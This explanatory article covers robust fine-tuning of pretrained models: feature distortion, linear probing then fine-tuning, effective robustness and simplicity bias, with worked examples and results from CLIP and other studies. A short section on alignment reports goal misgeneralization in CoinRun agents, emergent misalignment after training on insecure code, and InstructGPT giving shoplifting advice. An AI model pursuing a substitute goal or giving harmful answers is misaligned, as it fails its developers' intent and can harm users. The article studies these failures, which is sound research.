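# Robust fine-tuning: keeping a pretrained model's generalization through later training

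## What does it mean for fine-tuning to preserve generalization?

Robust fine-tuning is a set of techniques for adapting a machine-learning model to a new task while preserving its performance on inputs unlike the new training data. Developers usually build a model in two steps. In pretraining, they train it on a large and varied dataset, such as text or captioned images from the web. In fine-tuning, they continue training it on a smaller, narrower dataset, such as labelled photographs or examples of good answers to questions. Fine-tuning generally improves the model on data like that dataset and often makes it worse on other data. How much worse depends on what is measured, and researchers have used similar names for several different measurements.

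### A classifier for photographs, tested on sketches

Much of the early work used CLIP, a family of models from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images and their captions. Each model has two networks: one turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. In each batch of N image-caption pairs, training moves the two lists closer together for the N true pairs and further apart for the N² − N mismatched ones. The trained model can then sort images into categories without any training for that task, which is called zero-shot use. To do this, one writes a caption for each category ("a photo of a lemon", "a photo of a banana") and picks the category whose caption's list is closest to the image's.

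The image network outputs numbers called the image's features. The head is the last layer, which turns features into a score for each category. In zero-shot CLIP, the encoded captions serve as the head. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the model as f(x) = vᵀg(x), where x is the input, g(x) its features and v the head. Linear probing trains v and freezes g, while full fine-tuning updates both.

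The running example is CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories with about 1.28 million training images, and then tested on ImageNet-Sketch. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50 sketches for each of the same categories. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues ran this experiment on the best CLIP model and included four other shifted test sets. One of the four, ImageNetV2, consists of new photographs collected using the original ImageNet procedure.

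| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet photographs | ImageNetV2 | Sketches | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 60.9 | 73.4 |
| Linear probing | 85.2 | 75.8 | 58.7 | 72.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 76.8 | 57.9 | 68.6 |

Full fine-tuning gained 9.6 points on photographs and lost 3 on sketches. It gained 6.3 points on ImageNetV2, the shifted test set most like the training data. Linear probing also lost points on sketches, although it left the features unchanged.

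Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the fine-tuning set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. These labels are relative to the fine-tuning data, so they are slightly awkward for a zero-shot model that never trained on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues therefore refer instead to a reference distribution and a shifted one.

### Three losses that go by similar names

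The sketch result is a drop in OOD accuracy on an unchanged task. The model keeps its own head and classifies the same thousand categories, and only the style of picture differs. Kumar and colleagues trace part of this loss to feature distortion, in which full fine-tuning changes the features of some inputs and leaves others nearly unchanged. ID accuracy is a poor indicator of the loss. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model at two different learning rates, the results differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points on the shifted sets. A bigger pretraining set does not protect a model either. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang and Cheung, 2024) found that after fine-tuning on small datasets, the CLIP models with the most pretraining data lost the most robustness and ended up less robust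 than models pretrained on less data.

Forgetting is a loss on other tasks. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, fine-tuned CLIP on satellite pictures of ten kinds of landscape and then checked what had become of its ability to tell apart car models, textures, traffic signs and handwritten digits. For each of these other datasets they trained a fresh linear probe on the model's features, once before fine-tuning and once after, and subtracted:

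Δ = (probe accuracy after fine-tuning) − (probe accuracy before)

Under six fine-tuning methods, Δ was negative on every dataset other than the satellite pictures, except for textures under one method. The test uses a new head because fine-tuning the image network can shift its features out of alignment with CLIP's encoded captions. Zero-shot accuracy then collapses even though the features still separate the categories well. That misalignment doesn't affect a new probe, whose accuracy falls only when the features separate the categories less well. So a sketch test with the old head and a probe test with a new one can give different results for the same model, and both can be correct.

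Researchers working with smaller models could fine-tune on a new task and then retest on the old one, where a severe drop in performance has long been called catastrophic forgetting. But nobody can retest CLIP on everything it learned from 400 million web images, so any measurement of forgetting in a large pretrained model covers only the few datasets the experimenters picked.

The remaining loss concerns the goal that a model's skills serve. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for getting past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally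 straight past the coin. During training, reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. It occurs when an agent gets low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize some reward R′ other than the R it trained on. Their formal definition requires that reward in the new environment be low and that the agent's behavior be, on average, more probable under a mixture of goal-directed policies than under a mixture of policies that optimize nothing. An agent that fell into the first pit would not meet the second condition, so its failure would count as an ordinary failure of capability.

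Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the definition to any learning system, not only those that use reinforcement learning. They also require that the model still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to perform the task. Otherwise, the failure counts as one of capability. One of their examples shows why this distinction matters in practice. An agent had learned to visit a series of targets by following an expert partner. When paired with a partner that visited the targets in the worst order, it followed that partner too and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

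The CoinRun agents had no pretraining to lose, so this is a "loss" only relative to what the designers intended. Fine-tuning can produce something similar in a model that behaved well before. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes Betley and colleagues' finding of emergent misalignment, in which language models trained on insecure code began to give toxic answers to unrelated questions. Neither accuracy on sketches nor a linear probe can show whether a model's goal has changed. To test that, the experimenter has to find a situation in which the intended goal and its likely substitutes require different actions, and check that the model is still competent there.

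### Effective robustness

Comparing OOD accuracy between models has a problem that is easy to miss. A model that is better on photographs will usually be better on sketches too, for no reason that deserves the name of robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings and found that for several natural shifts, accuracy on the ordinary test set predicts accuracy on the shifted one closely. They defined effective robustness as whatever a model has beyond that prediction:

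ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f))

Here Acc_ref is accuracy on the reference (ID) test set, Acc_shift is accuracy on the shifted (OOD) one, and β is the baseline. To get β, Taori and colleagues took the 78 models in their collection that had only standard ImageNet training, converted each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), and fitted a straight line.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the baseline is that the odds of a right answer on sketches are one third of the odds on photographs, which is a line of slope 1 shifted down by ln 3 on the logit scale. A model with 75% accuracy on photographs has odds of 3 to 1, so its baseline on sketches is even odds, or 50%. A model with 90% has odds of 9 to 1, so its baseline is 3 to 1, or 75%. If a zero-shot model scores 75% on photographs and 65% on sketches, its effective robustness is 65 − 50 = +15 points. If it scores 90% and 70%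 after fine-tuning, its effective robustness is 70 − 75 = −5 points. Fine-tuning has raised its accuracy on sketches by 5 points but lowered its effective robustness by 20 points.

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in real models. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, they tested pretrained models after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Effective robustness rose, peaked and then fell, while ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising. By the end of training, this robustness had disappeared on ImageNetV2, though some remained on two harder shifted datasets. So the claim that fine-tuning "reduces robustness" may mean that a model got worse on unfamiliar data, or only that it improved by less than expected from its new ID accuracy. To distinguish these cases, Taori and colleagues paired their measure with relative robustness,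 the change in accuracy on shifted data that an intervention causes, which is +5 in the invented example.

The baseline is also open to challenge. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference test set, and the ImageNet models looked more robust when the reference was a YFCC test set. Once Shi and colleagues controlled for both test sets, much of the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models disappeared. This is a serious objection to some early claims about how exceptional zero-shot CLIP was. It does not affect the fall from 60.9% to 57.9% on sketches, because that result comes from comparing one model before and after fine-tuning, which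 needs no baseline.

### Language models, and a measure of distance

Language models go through more stages. Developers first train a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text. This pretraining produces a base model. They then typically apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example outputs, such as good replies to users' requests. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows. People compare pairs of the model's outputs, developers train a reward model to predict those preferences, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model toward outputs that the reward model scores highly. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

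Since a language model's output is a probability distribution over possible texts, one can ask how far a later stage has moved it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q over outputs y,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a base model refuses a certain prompt half the time and otherwise complies, and that after fine-tuning it refuses 90% of the time. The divergence of the fine-tuned model from the base model is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Identical distributions would give zero. The direction matters, since the divergence of the base model from the fine-tuned model is about 0.51. The choice of prompts matters too, because a fine-tuned model may be very close to its base model on the prompts used for the measurement and far from it on others.

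### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment training is fine-tuning that aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. Its data can cover only a small share of the situations a widely used model will encounter, so developers rely on generalization for the rest. Kumar and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and training from scratch minimize the same loss and differ only in where they start. If two models fit the fine-tuning data equally well but behave differently elsewhere, the starting point is one of the few possible explanations. Shah and colleagues describe two settings of a model's parameters that score equally on the training data but differently on new data. Which one training reaches depends on chance and on the model's inductive biases (the kinds of solution its training favors). For a fine-tuned language model, much of that bias comes from pretraining.

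Shah and colleagues give InstructGPT as a possible example from a deployed system. OpenAI fine-tuned this language model on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice, while GPT-3, the pretrained model behind it, just continued the prompt with more questions of the same sort. They speculate that the fine-tuning data contained few harmful requests, so "give an informative answer" fitted the data as well as "give an informative answer unless it would do harm". But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first and may have rewarded such answers. In that case the feedback was at fault, and the model generalized from it correctly. Shah and colleagues leave the question open, and it seems hard to settle from the output alone.

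More varied training data help when developers know what to vary. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved generalization. But the experimenters already knew that the coin's position was the problem, and Shah and colleagues regard anticipating every relevant kind of variety as the core difficulty. Broad pretraining is attractive partly because it supplies variety that nobody had to anticipate.

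It is much less clear whether keeping that breadth also keeps a model pursuing the right goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the consequences of actions and one that scores them. If the scoring part has a systematic bias, better predictions make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong outcome. In such a case, a fine-tuning method that preserved everything a model could do in unfamiliar situations might make the model's behavior there worse.

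## Why can full fine-tuning hurt accuracy on unfamiliar data?

Fine-tuning CLIP on photographs lowered its accuracy on sketches. This could happen because the features it computes for sketches changed, because the head that classifies inputs from those features changed, or both. The best-known explanation, which Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion, involves both. Full fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the training data more than those of other inputs. The head adjusts to the changed features, so it fits the features of other inputs badly. Kumar and colleagues proved that this occurs in a model simple enough to analyze exactly.

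### How the gradient distorts features

The model is a two-layer linear network:

f(x) = vᵀBx

The input x is a list of d numbers. The matrix B turns it into k features, and the head v combines those into one output. Typical sizes might be d = 10,000 and k = 100. The correct outputs come from a network of the same form, with feature matrix B\* and head v\*. Pretraining has produced a matrix B₀ close to B\*. The head v is new, so it starts at zero or at random values.

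Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and Y the list of correct outputs. Training reduces the squared error ‖XBᵀv − Y‖². The gradient of this error with respect to B, which determines how each training step changes B, is

2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX.

The X at the end means that every step adds some combination of training inputs to the rows of B. If a direction u is at right angles to all the training inputs, then Xu = 0, so the gradient multiplied by u is also zero and Bu keeps its pretrained value however long training lasts. If the training inputs span 5,000 of the 10,000 dimensions, B changes along those 5,000 and stays fixed along the rest.

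For example, suppose each input has two numbers and the model has only one feature, so B = (b₁, b₂) and v is a single number. The correct output is x₁ + x₂, so the correct input weights are (1, 1). Pretraining has found a perfect feature, B = (0.707, 0.707), and only the right value of v is missing. The training set is one input, (1, 0), with label 1.

Linear probing keeps B fixed and solves v × 0.707 = 1, which gives v = 1.414. The resulting weights are (1, 1), which are also correct for the input (0, 1), which was not in the training data.

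Full fine-tuning starts from v = 0 and changes v and b₁ together. It can't change b₂, because the training input is zero there. The remaining error is r = 1 − vb₁. In the limit of very small training steps, called gradient flow, v changes at the rate 2rb₁ and b₁ at the rate 2rv. So v² and b₁² grow equally fast, and v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −0.5. Training ends when vb₁ = 1. These two conditions give v = 0.884 and b₁ = 1.132.

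| | v | b₁ | b₂ | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear probing | 1.414 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.884 | 1.132 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Correct answer | | | | 1 | 1 |

Both methods fit the training example perfectly. Full fine-tuning fit it partly by enlarging b₁, so v stopped growing before it reached 1.414, the value still required with b₂ to get the output on (0, 1) right. Stopping training earlier would only make that output smaller. If v did reach 1.414, the fixed difference would raise b₁ to 1.58 and the output on the training example to 2.24.

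The size of the error depends on the head's starting value. If v starts at 2, the output on (0, 1) ends up too large, at 1.37. If v starts at 1.414, the training error is already zero, so fine-tuning doesn't change the weights. This is the reasoning behind training the head first.

### The general result

In their main theorem, Kumar and colleagues proved that at every moment of full fine-tuning the square root of the OOD error is at least

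√σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ].

In words, full fine-tuning must make errors outside the span of the training data if the pretrained features are good, the head starts far from the correct one, and the features depend partly on directions that the training data lack. Here w\* is the correct weights on the input, and σ measures how far the OOD data extend in their narrowest direction. The other three quantities correspond to the three conditions.

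The bound depends on feature quality through ε, the distance between the pretrained features and the ideal ones. With perfect features, ε is zero, linear probing makes no OOD error, and full fine-tuning always makes some. As the features get worse, the bound falls and eventually guarantees nothing. Worse features probably don't make fine-tuning safer. The bound falls because an error already in the features might cancel one that fine-tuning introduces, which Kumar and colleagues consider unlikely but could not rule out.

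Head misalignment, φ, measures how poorly the starting head v₀ aligns with the optimal head v\*, and is defined by φ² = |(v₀ᵀv\*)² − (v\*ᵀv\*)²|. It is usually large when the head starts out random or at zero. The more the head has to change during fine-tuning, the more the features change too, because training conserves a quantity like v² − b₁², where v is the head weight and b₁ is a feature weight.

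The angle θ is the largest angle between the directions that the features depend on and the directions missing from the training data. If one of the feature directions lies within the training data, cos θ is zero and the bound again guarantees nothing. In the small example, this would happen if B₀ were (1, 0), because fine-tuning would then only rescale the feature. Because θ is the largest angle, the theorem guarantees errors in some unseen directions, though not in all.

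In the small example, where the OOD inputs vary independently in both directions with a mean square of 1, the bound is 0.24 and the actual value at the end of training is 0.38.

The theory also explains why full fine-tuning does better on familiar data. When the pretrained features are slightly wrong, no head can fit the task exactly. Full fine-tuning can correct the features wherever it has data, so it does better than linear probing in distribution, but worse out of distribution if the features were good to begin with.

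### Ten distribution shifts

To test whether real networks behave this way, Kumar and colleagues compared the two methods on ten distribution shifts, using CLIP models and models pretrained with MoCo, a method that learns from images without labels. In the Living-17 dataset, models sorted animals into 17 categories. The bear category, for example, had black bears and sloth bears in training but brown bears and polar bears in the OOD test. In another task, models learned to classify satellite images of North America and were then tested on images of Africa and Europe.

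Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy in-distribution (ID) and 59.3% out-of-distribution (OOD). Linear probing averaged 82.9% ID and 66.2% OOD, and it was more accurate than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD test sets.

The biggest gap was on DomainNet, which has images of the same kinds of object in different styles. After training on sketches, full fine-tuning scored 55.5% on the other styles and linear probing scored 79.7%. Full fine-tuning also scored lower on new sketches (84.5% against 89.4%), so its lower accuracy on unfamiliar styles didn't come with higher accuracy on the familiar one. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set, about 20,000 images, may have been too small. Without DomainNet, the average OOD gap would still be 5 points, down from 6.9.

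Stopping full fine-tuning at the right moment would fix the problem if the cause were ordinary overfitting, but it did not in tests by Kumar and colleagues. They used the OOD test data to choose settings for both full fine-tuning and linear probing, and to decide when to stop full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3% on OOD data, against 67.1% for linear probing. The satellite images were an exception, with 40.2% for full fine-tuning and 37.1% for linear probing.

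The theory predicts most of the exceptions. Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on the two test sets most like the training data, ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, with a lead of almost ten points on CIFAR-10.1. It also won on Living-17, by 71% to 66% OOD, when the experimenters used an older MoCo model whose features were 10 points less accurate on ImageNet. With the better MoCo model, linear probing had won by 82.2% to 77.8%.

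### Do the features move as predicted?

These accuracies fit the theory, but they could have other causes. A more direct check is to measure how far each image's features move during fine-tuning. On Living-17, the average distance was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. ID features moved further, as the theory predicts, but the gap is small. In the linear model, the features of an input completely outside the training data don't change at all, while here the features of unfamiliar animals moved 89% as far as those of familiar ones. Some movement is expected, because real brown bears have a lot in common with black bears. On the satellite images, the result contradicted the prediction, with OOD features moving further (0.0562) than ID features (0.0487).

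The contradiction was clearer with CLIP. *Lipsum-FT* (Nam, Heo and Lee, 2024) repeated the measurement on several CLIP models fine-tuned on DomainNet photographs or on ImageNet. Features moved at least as much on the shifted images as on the familiar ones, and on DomainNet they moved more. Accuracy on shifted data still fell, for example from 56.9% to 50.6% for one model on DomainNet sketches.

Nam and colleagues propose that fine-tuning weakens the link between CLIP's image features and its text encodings. They paired images with 10,000 random strings of text and measured how much the match scores changed after fine-tuning. Across several fine-tuning methods, models with smaller changes kept more of their accuracy on shifted data. This is only a correlation, and the measure is another way to gauge how far a model has moved from zero-shot CLIP, so the result offers only a limited explanation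 of why accuracy falls.

The distance that features move may be the wrong thing to measure, because features could move far together and remain just as useful, or move slightly and lose a distinction that mattered. *Feature Protection For Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2024) tested usefulness instead. It fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, saved copies of the model during training, and fitted a new head to each copy's features using data from the shifted domain. Accuracy still fell from copy to copy, so the features themselves had become less useful for the shifted data, and a head fitted to ImageNet images can't be the whole problem. This agrees with the linear theory. In the small example, the weights after fine-tuning are (1.13v, 0.71v), and no choice of v makes them (1, 1).

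Two separate experiments also give indirect evidence about the effect of the starting head. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a mid-sized CLIP model on ImageNet from a random head, and Nam and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of model from a head built from CLIP's encoded captions. The two models reached similar accuracy on ImageNet (81.7% and 82.8%), but on ImageNet-Sketch the random start gave 40.5% and the caption start 48.0%, slightly above the zero-shot model's 46.7%. Each group chose its own training settings, which may explain some of the difference, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

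### Losses with frozen features

CLIP can lose accuracy on shifted data even when its features are frozen, and feature distortion cannot explain that loss. In figures from CLIP's developers that Wortsman and colleagues reprint, training a linear classifier on the frozen features raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4% but lowered average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 73.3% to 71.8%. That average includes a gain of almost 6 points on ImageNetV2. On the other four sets, accuracy fell by an average of 3.3 points.

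Wortsman and colleagues' own runs allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of loss.

| Accuracy (%) | Zero-shot | New head, frozen features | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 |
| Artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 |
| Hard photographs (ImageNet-A) | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 |
| Average of five shifted sets | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 |

On average, most of the accuracy loss appears only when the features change. For sketches, however, 2.2 of the 3 points are lost before the features change. The columns come from separate training runs, so the differences between them are approximate, but they suggest that no single mechanism explains the loss on every test set.

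In the linear theory, a probe on perfect features learns the correct head. CLIP's features are not perfect in that sense, and a head trained only on photographs can put weight on whatever best separates photographs. If color helps tell lemons from limes, the new head may rely on color, which doesn't help with a pencil sketch. The zero-shot head comes from captions, which people write for drawings as well as photographs. This could plausibly explain the accuracy lost with frozen features, though the accuracy figures alone don't establish it.

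### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to rely on simple cues, such as texture or background, even when more complex cues would be more reliable. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) argues that this tendency, called simplicity bias, partly explains the effects of fine-tuning.

Trivedi and colleagues tested it with images they call dominoes, which join a small photograph of an object to a handwritten digit. The photograph determines the correct label, but each category also has its own digit, such as 2 for birds. In the training sets, the digit matched the category 95%, 99% or 100% of the time. For the hardest test, they took photographs from a different collection and paired them with random digits, so the digits no longer helped predict the label.

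| Accuracy (%) with random digits | 95% match in training | 99% match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 79.1 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.2 | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| Training from scratch | 18.2 | 12.0 | 10.6 |

When the digits still matched, full fine-tuning scored about 98% or more on the new photographs and beat linear probing, because it had learned to read the digits. The pretrained network already had features good enough for about 77% accuracy from the photographs alone, but full fine-tuning made little use of them because the digits were an easier cue. Training from scratch did even worse, scoring barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

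Feature distortion doesn't obviously predict this result. Every training image contained both a photograph and a digit, so the test digits were familiar, and the biggest change was in how they were paired with photographs. But the two explanations can work together. In the linear network, each feature changes in proportion to the weight the head gives it. Once the head relies on a simple cue, the features behind that cue receive most of the further training, leaving little for the complex ones. Trivedi and colleagues make a similar point about heads that reach a low training error through simple features alone. They also suspect such shortcuts on DomainNet, where their fully fine-tuned model fitted the training sketches well but reached only 76% on new sketches, compared with 89% for linear probing.

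The two causes call for different remedies. Keeping features close to their pretrained values may reduce distortion, but the head can still learn the wrong cue from them. With a 100% match between photograph and digit, the training data can't distinguish "classify the photograph" from "read the digit", just as CoinRun's training levels couldn't distinguish reaching the coin from going right. Linear probing did well here because ImageNet pretraining had made objects easier than digits to read from the features, so it might not have done well with a different pretrained model.

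### When changing the features helps

In other experiments, linear probing has done worse than full fine-tuning on unfamiliar data. Kumar and colleagues trained a MoCo model on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and tested it on similar categories from another collection, STL. Linear probing was more accurate than full fine-tuning, at 85.1% to 82.4%. Trivedi and colleagues used the same kind of pretrained model and the same datasets, but in their runs full fine-tuning was more accurate on both STL and CIFAR-10.1, by between 3.5 and 8 points. Full fine-tuning also changed the features more than any other method they tried on CIFAR-10. The ranking of the two methods can evidently depend on training settings as well as on the data.

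*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) makes a broader comparison of seven fine-tuning strategies across six training domains. Linear probing had the lowest average OOD accuracy, 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, 73%. The other strategies were close to full fine-tuning. This is further evidence against a general rule that changing features harms OOD accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues' theorem applies only when the pretrained features already suit the task, so this result does not necessarily refute it. But that condition needs an independent test. If "good features" just means features on which probing wins, no result could count against the theory. The experiment with the older MoCo model avoided this problem because its features were known to be worse from their ImageNet accuracy. A stronger test would compare many pretrained models, with feature quality measured in advance.

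*EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) offers a small comparison of full fine-tuning and a frozen probe on recordings of brain activity. Full fine-tuning did worse in 28 of 109 conditions, and the outcome depended heavily on the model. EEGPT got worse in 19 of 24 conditions, with an average loss of 5.1 points across all 24, while CBraMod improved in 19 of 25, with an average gain of 5.9 points. The paper attributes EEGPT's losses to feature distortion but doesn't try a remedy that would test this explanation. The difference between the models shows that a small fine-tuning set is not enough by itself to cause the damage.

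### Learning a new feature without distorting the old ones

Kumar and colleagues' theory treats pretrained features as worth preserving, but many tasks need features that pretraining did not supply. Two theoretical papers from 2026 analyze when a network can keep its old features and still learn new ones.

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives exact error formulas for diagonal linear networks, in which each input number passes through its own chain of weights. Fine-tuning falls into one of four regimes, depending on the sizes of the starting weights. The regimes differ in how much the network reuses old features and learns new ones. Smaller starting weights in the earlier layers let the network do both, which helps when the new task needs only some of the pretrained features.

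*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a more realistic network with a nonlinear step between its layers: hidden units output zero whenever their input is negative. Pretraining has found m of the m + 1 features the task needs, and one spare unit has weights close to zero. The paper's method trains the head much faster than the hidden layer, so the head stays close to the best one for the current features. The spare unit then turns toward the missing feature much faster than the other units move, because a unit's turning speed is inversely proportional to the square of its size. In the limiting case, the old features do not change. The number of examples needed grows with the number of input dimensions d and does not depend on m, whereas learning all the features from scratch would need at least on the order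 of m × d.

The proof assumes that the features are at right angles to each other, but Boursier and Flammarion dropped that assumption in a simulation with 20 old features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples. They measured distortion by fitting a new head and testing it on the original pretraining task. Full fine-tuning distorted the old features considerably, while training the head faster left them almost intact. Both methods fitted the training data almost perfectly, so the training error did not reveal this difference. Because the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, the simulation shows that distortion can hurt when data are scarce, but not what happens under a shift like the one from photographs to sketches.

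Kumar and colleagues had tried a mild version of the same idea on real images. When they trained the head ten times faster than the rest of the network on Living-17, OOD accuracy rose from 77.7% to 80.4%, which closed a little over half the gap to the 82.2% that linear probing reached.

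## Does training the output layer first prevent the damage?

Raising the head's learning rate narrows the gap, but the features still start to move while the head is wrong. A simple alternative is to finish training the head before changing anything else. Kumar and colleagues call this LP-FT, for linear probing then fine-tuning. It has two steps:

1. Freeze the pretrained network and train a head on its features, as in ordinary linear probing.
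2. Unfreeze the network and fine-tune all of it, starting from that head and usually with a smaller learning rate than full fine-tuning would use.

Probing takes little compute, so LP-FT needs about as much as full fine-tuning. For ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues equalized the compute by giving each of LP-FT's two stages five passes through the data and full fine-tuning ten. Practitioners already used LP-FT as a rule of thumb, but not to protect accuracy on unfamiliar data.

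### What the theory guarantees

In the two-dimensional example, probing gives v = 1.414, which leaves no training error. The gradients for v and b₁ are both proportional to the training error, so fine-tuning changes nothing and the output on the unseen input stays correct.

Kumar and colleagues' Proposition 3.7 extends this to linear networks of any size. If the pretrained features are perfect, the probed head gives exactly the right outputs, so every gradient is zero and the OOD error stays at zero. But linear probing alone already achieves zero OOD error with perfect features, so the proof covers only a case that fine-tuning cannot improve. Kumar and colleagues call it a first-cut result. For imperfect features, they proved a lower bound on the error of full fine-tuning but could not prove an upper bound on the error of LP-FT.

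A slightly larger invented example shows how LP-FT can help when the features are imperfect. Suppose each input has three numbers, the correct weights are (1, 1, 1), and pretraining produced the single feature B = (0.9, 1.1, 1). The training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both with label 1.

| | Final v | Outputs on the training inputs | Output on (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.990 | 0.89 and 1.09 | 0.99 |
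| Full fine-tuning from v = 0 | 0.853 | 1 and 1 | 0.85 |
| LP-FT | 0.993 | 1 and 1 | 0.99 |
| Correct answer | | 1 and 1 | 1 |

No value of v fits both training inputs, so probing leaves a small error. Fine-tuning then removes that error by adjusting b₁ and b₂, and v barely moves. The example works because pretraining set the third weight correctly. If that weight had been wrong, none of the three methods could have corrected it, because both training inputs are zero in the third coordinate.

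### Results on the ten shifts

LP-FT had the best averages in the ten-shift experiment.

| Average accuracy (%) | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

LP-FT averaged just over 60% accuracy on the four shifted ImageNet test sets, compared with 58% for linear probing and 48% for full fine-tuning. Combining the two steps helped most clearly when the model was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL, where LP-FT reached 90.7%, more than 5 points above either method alone.

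The satellite images were an exception. LP-FT scored 51.8% in-distribution, below full fine-tuning's 56.5%, and its OOD accuracy was about the same as linear probing's. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the pretrained features may have been poor for this task. When they repeated the Living-17 animal experiment with two CLIP models, LP-FT was slightly less accurate OOD than linear probing. It scored 77.0% and 86.1%, compared with 78.6% and 87.6% for linear probing and 67.3% and 81.5% for full fine-tuning.

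The features moved much less under LP-FT than under full fine-tuning, as the theory predicts. On Living-17, the average distance was 0.0011 for ID images and 0.0009 for OOD images, nearly 20 times less. On the satellite images, the reduction was only about ninefold. Some of this reduction may come from the smaller learning rate rather than the better head. When Trivedi and colleagues ran LP-FT, to get acceptable results they had to use very small learning rates in the fine-tuning step and freeze the network's normalization statistics and settings.

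### Why the features move less

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, analyze LP-FT in more realistic networks. They use the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a network's outputs as a linear function of small changes in its parameters. Under this approximation, one step of fine-tuning changes the features of an input x by

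η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ.

Here η is the learning rate, K(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly training on example xᵢ affects the features of x, and V₀ is the starting head. The error δᵢ is the correct answer minus the model's predicted probabilities. With two categories, a model that gives each a 50% probability has an error of (0.5, −0.5). If probing raises the probability of the right category to 90%, the error shrinks to (0.1, −0.1), and the example moves the features one fifth as far, other things being equal.

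The size of the head also matters, which the earlier theory did not make clear. V₀ appears once in the formula for the change in features and twice in the formula for the resulting change in the outputs, so doubling the head doubles the feature movement in a step and quadruples its effect on the outputs. A given change in the outputs therefore needs only about half as much feature movement.

Probing greatly enlarges the head. The training loss keeps falling as correct predictions become more confident, and while the features are frozen, only the head can increase that confidence. Tomihari and Sato measured this growth in RoBERTa, a language model, after adding new heads for classifying text. On RTE, a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, probing increased the head's size from about 0.8 to about 30. The features then moved 3.3 units during fine-tuning, compared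 with 21.2 without probing. Artificially enlarging the head before fine-tuning also generally reduced this movement, so head size itself affects how far the features move.

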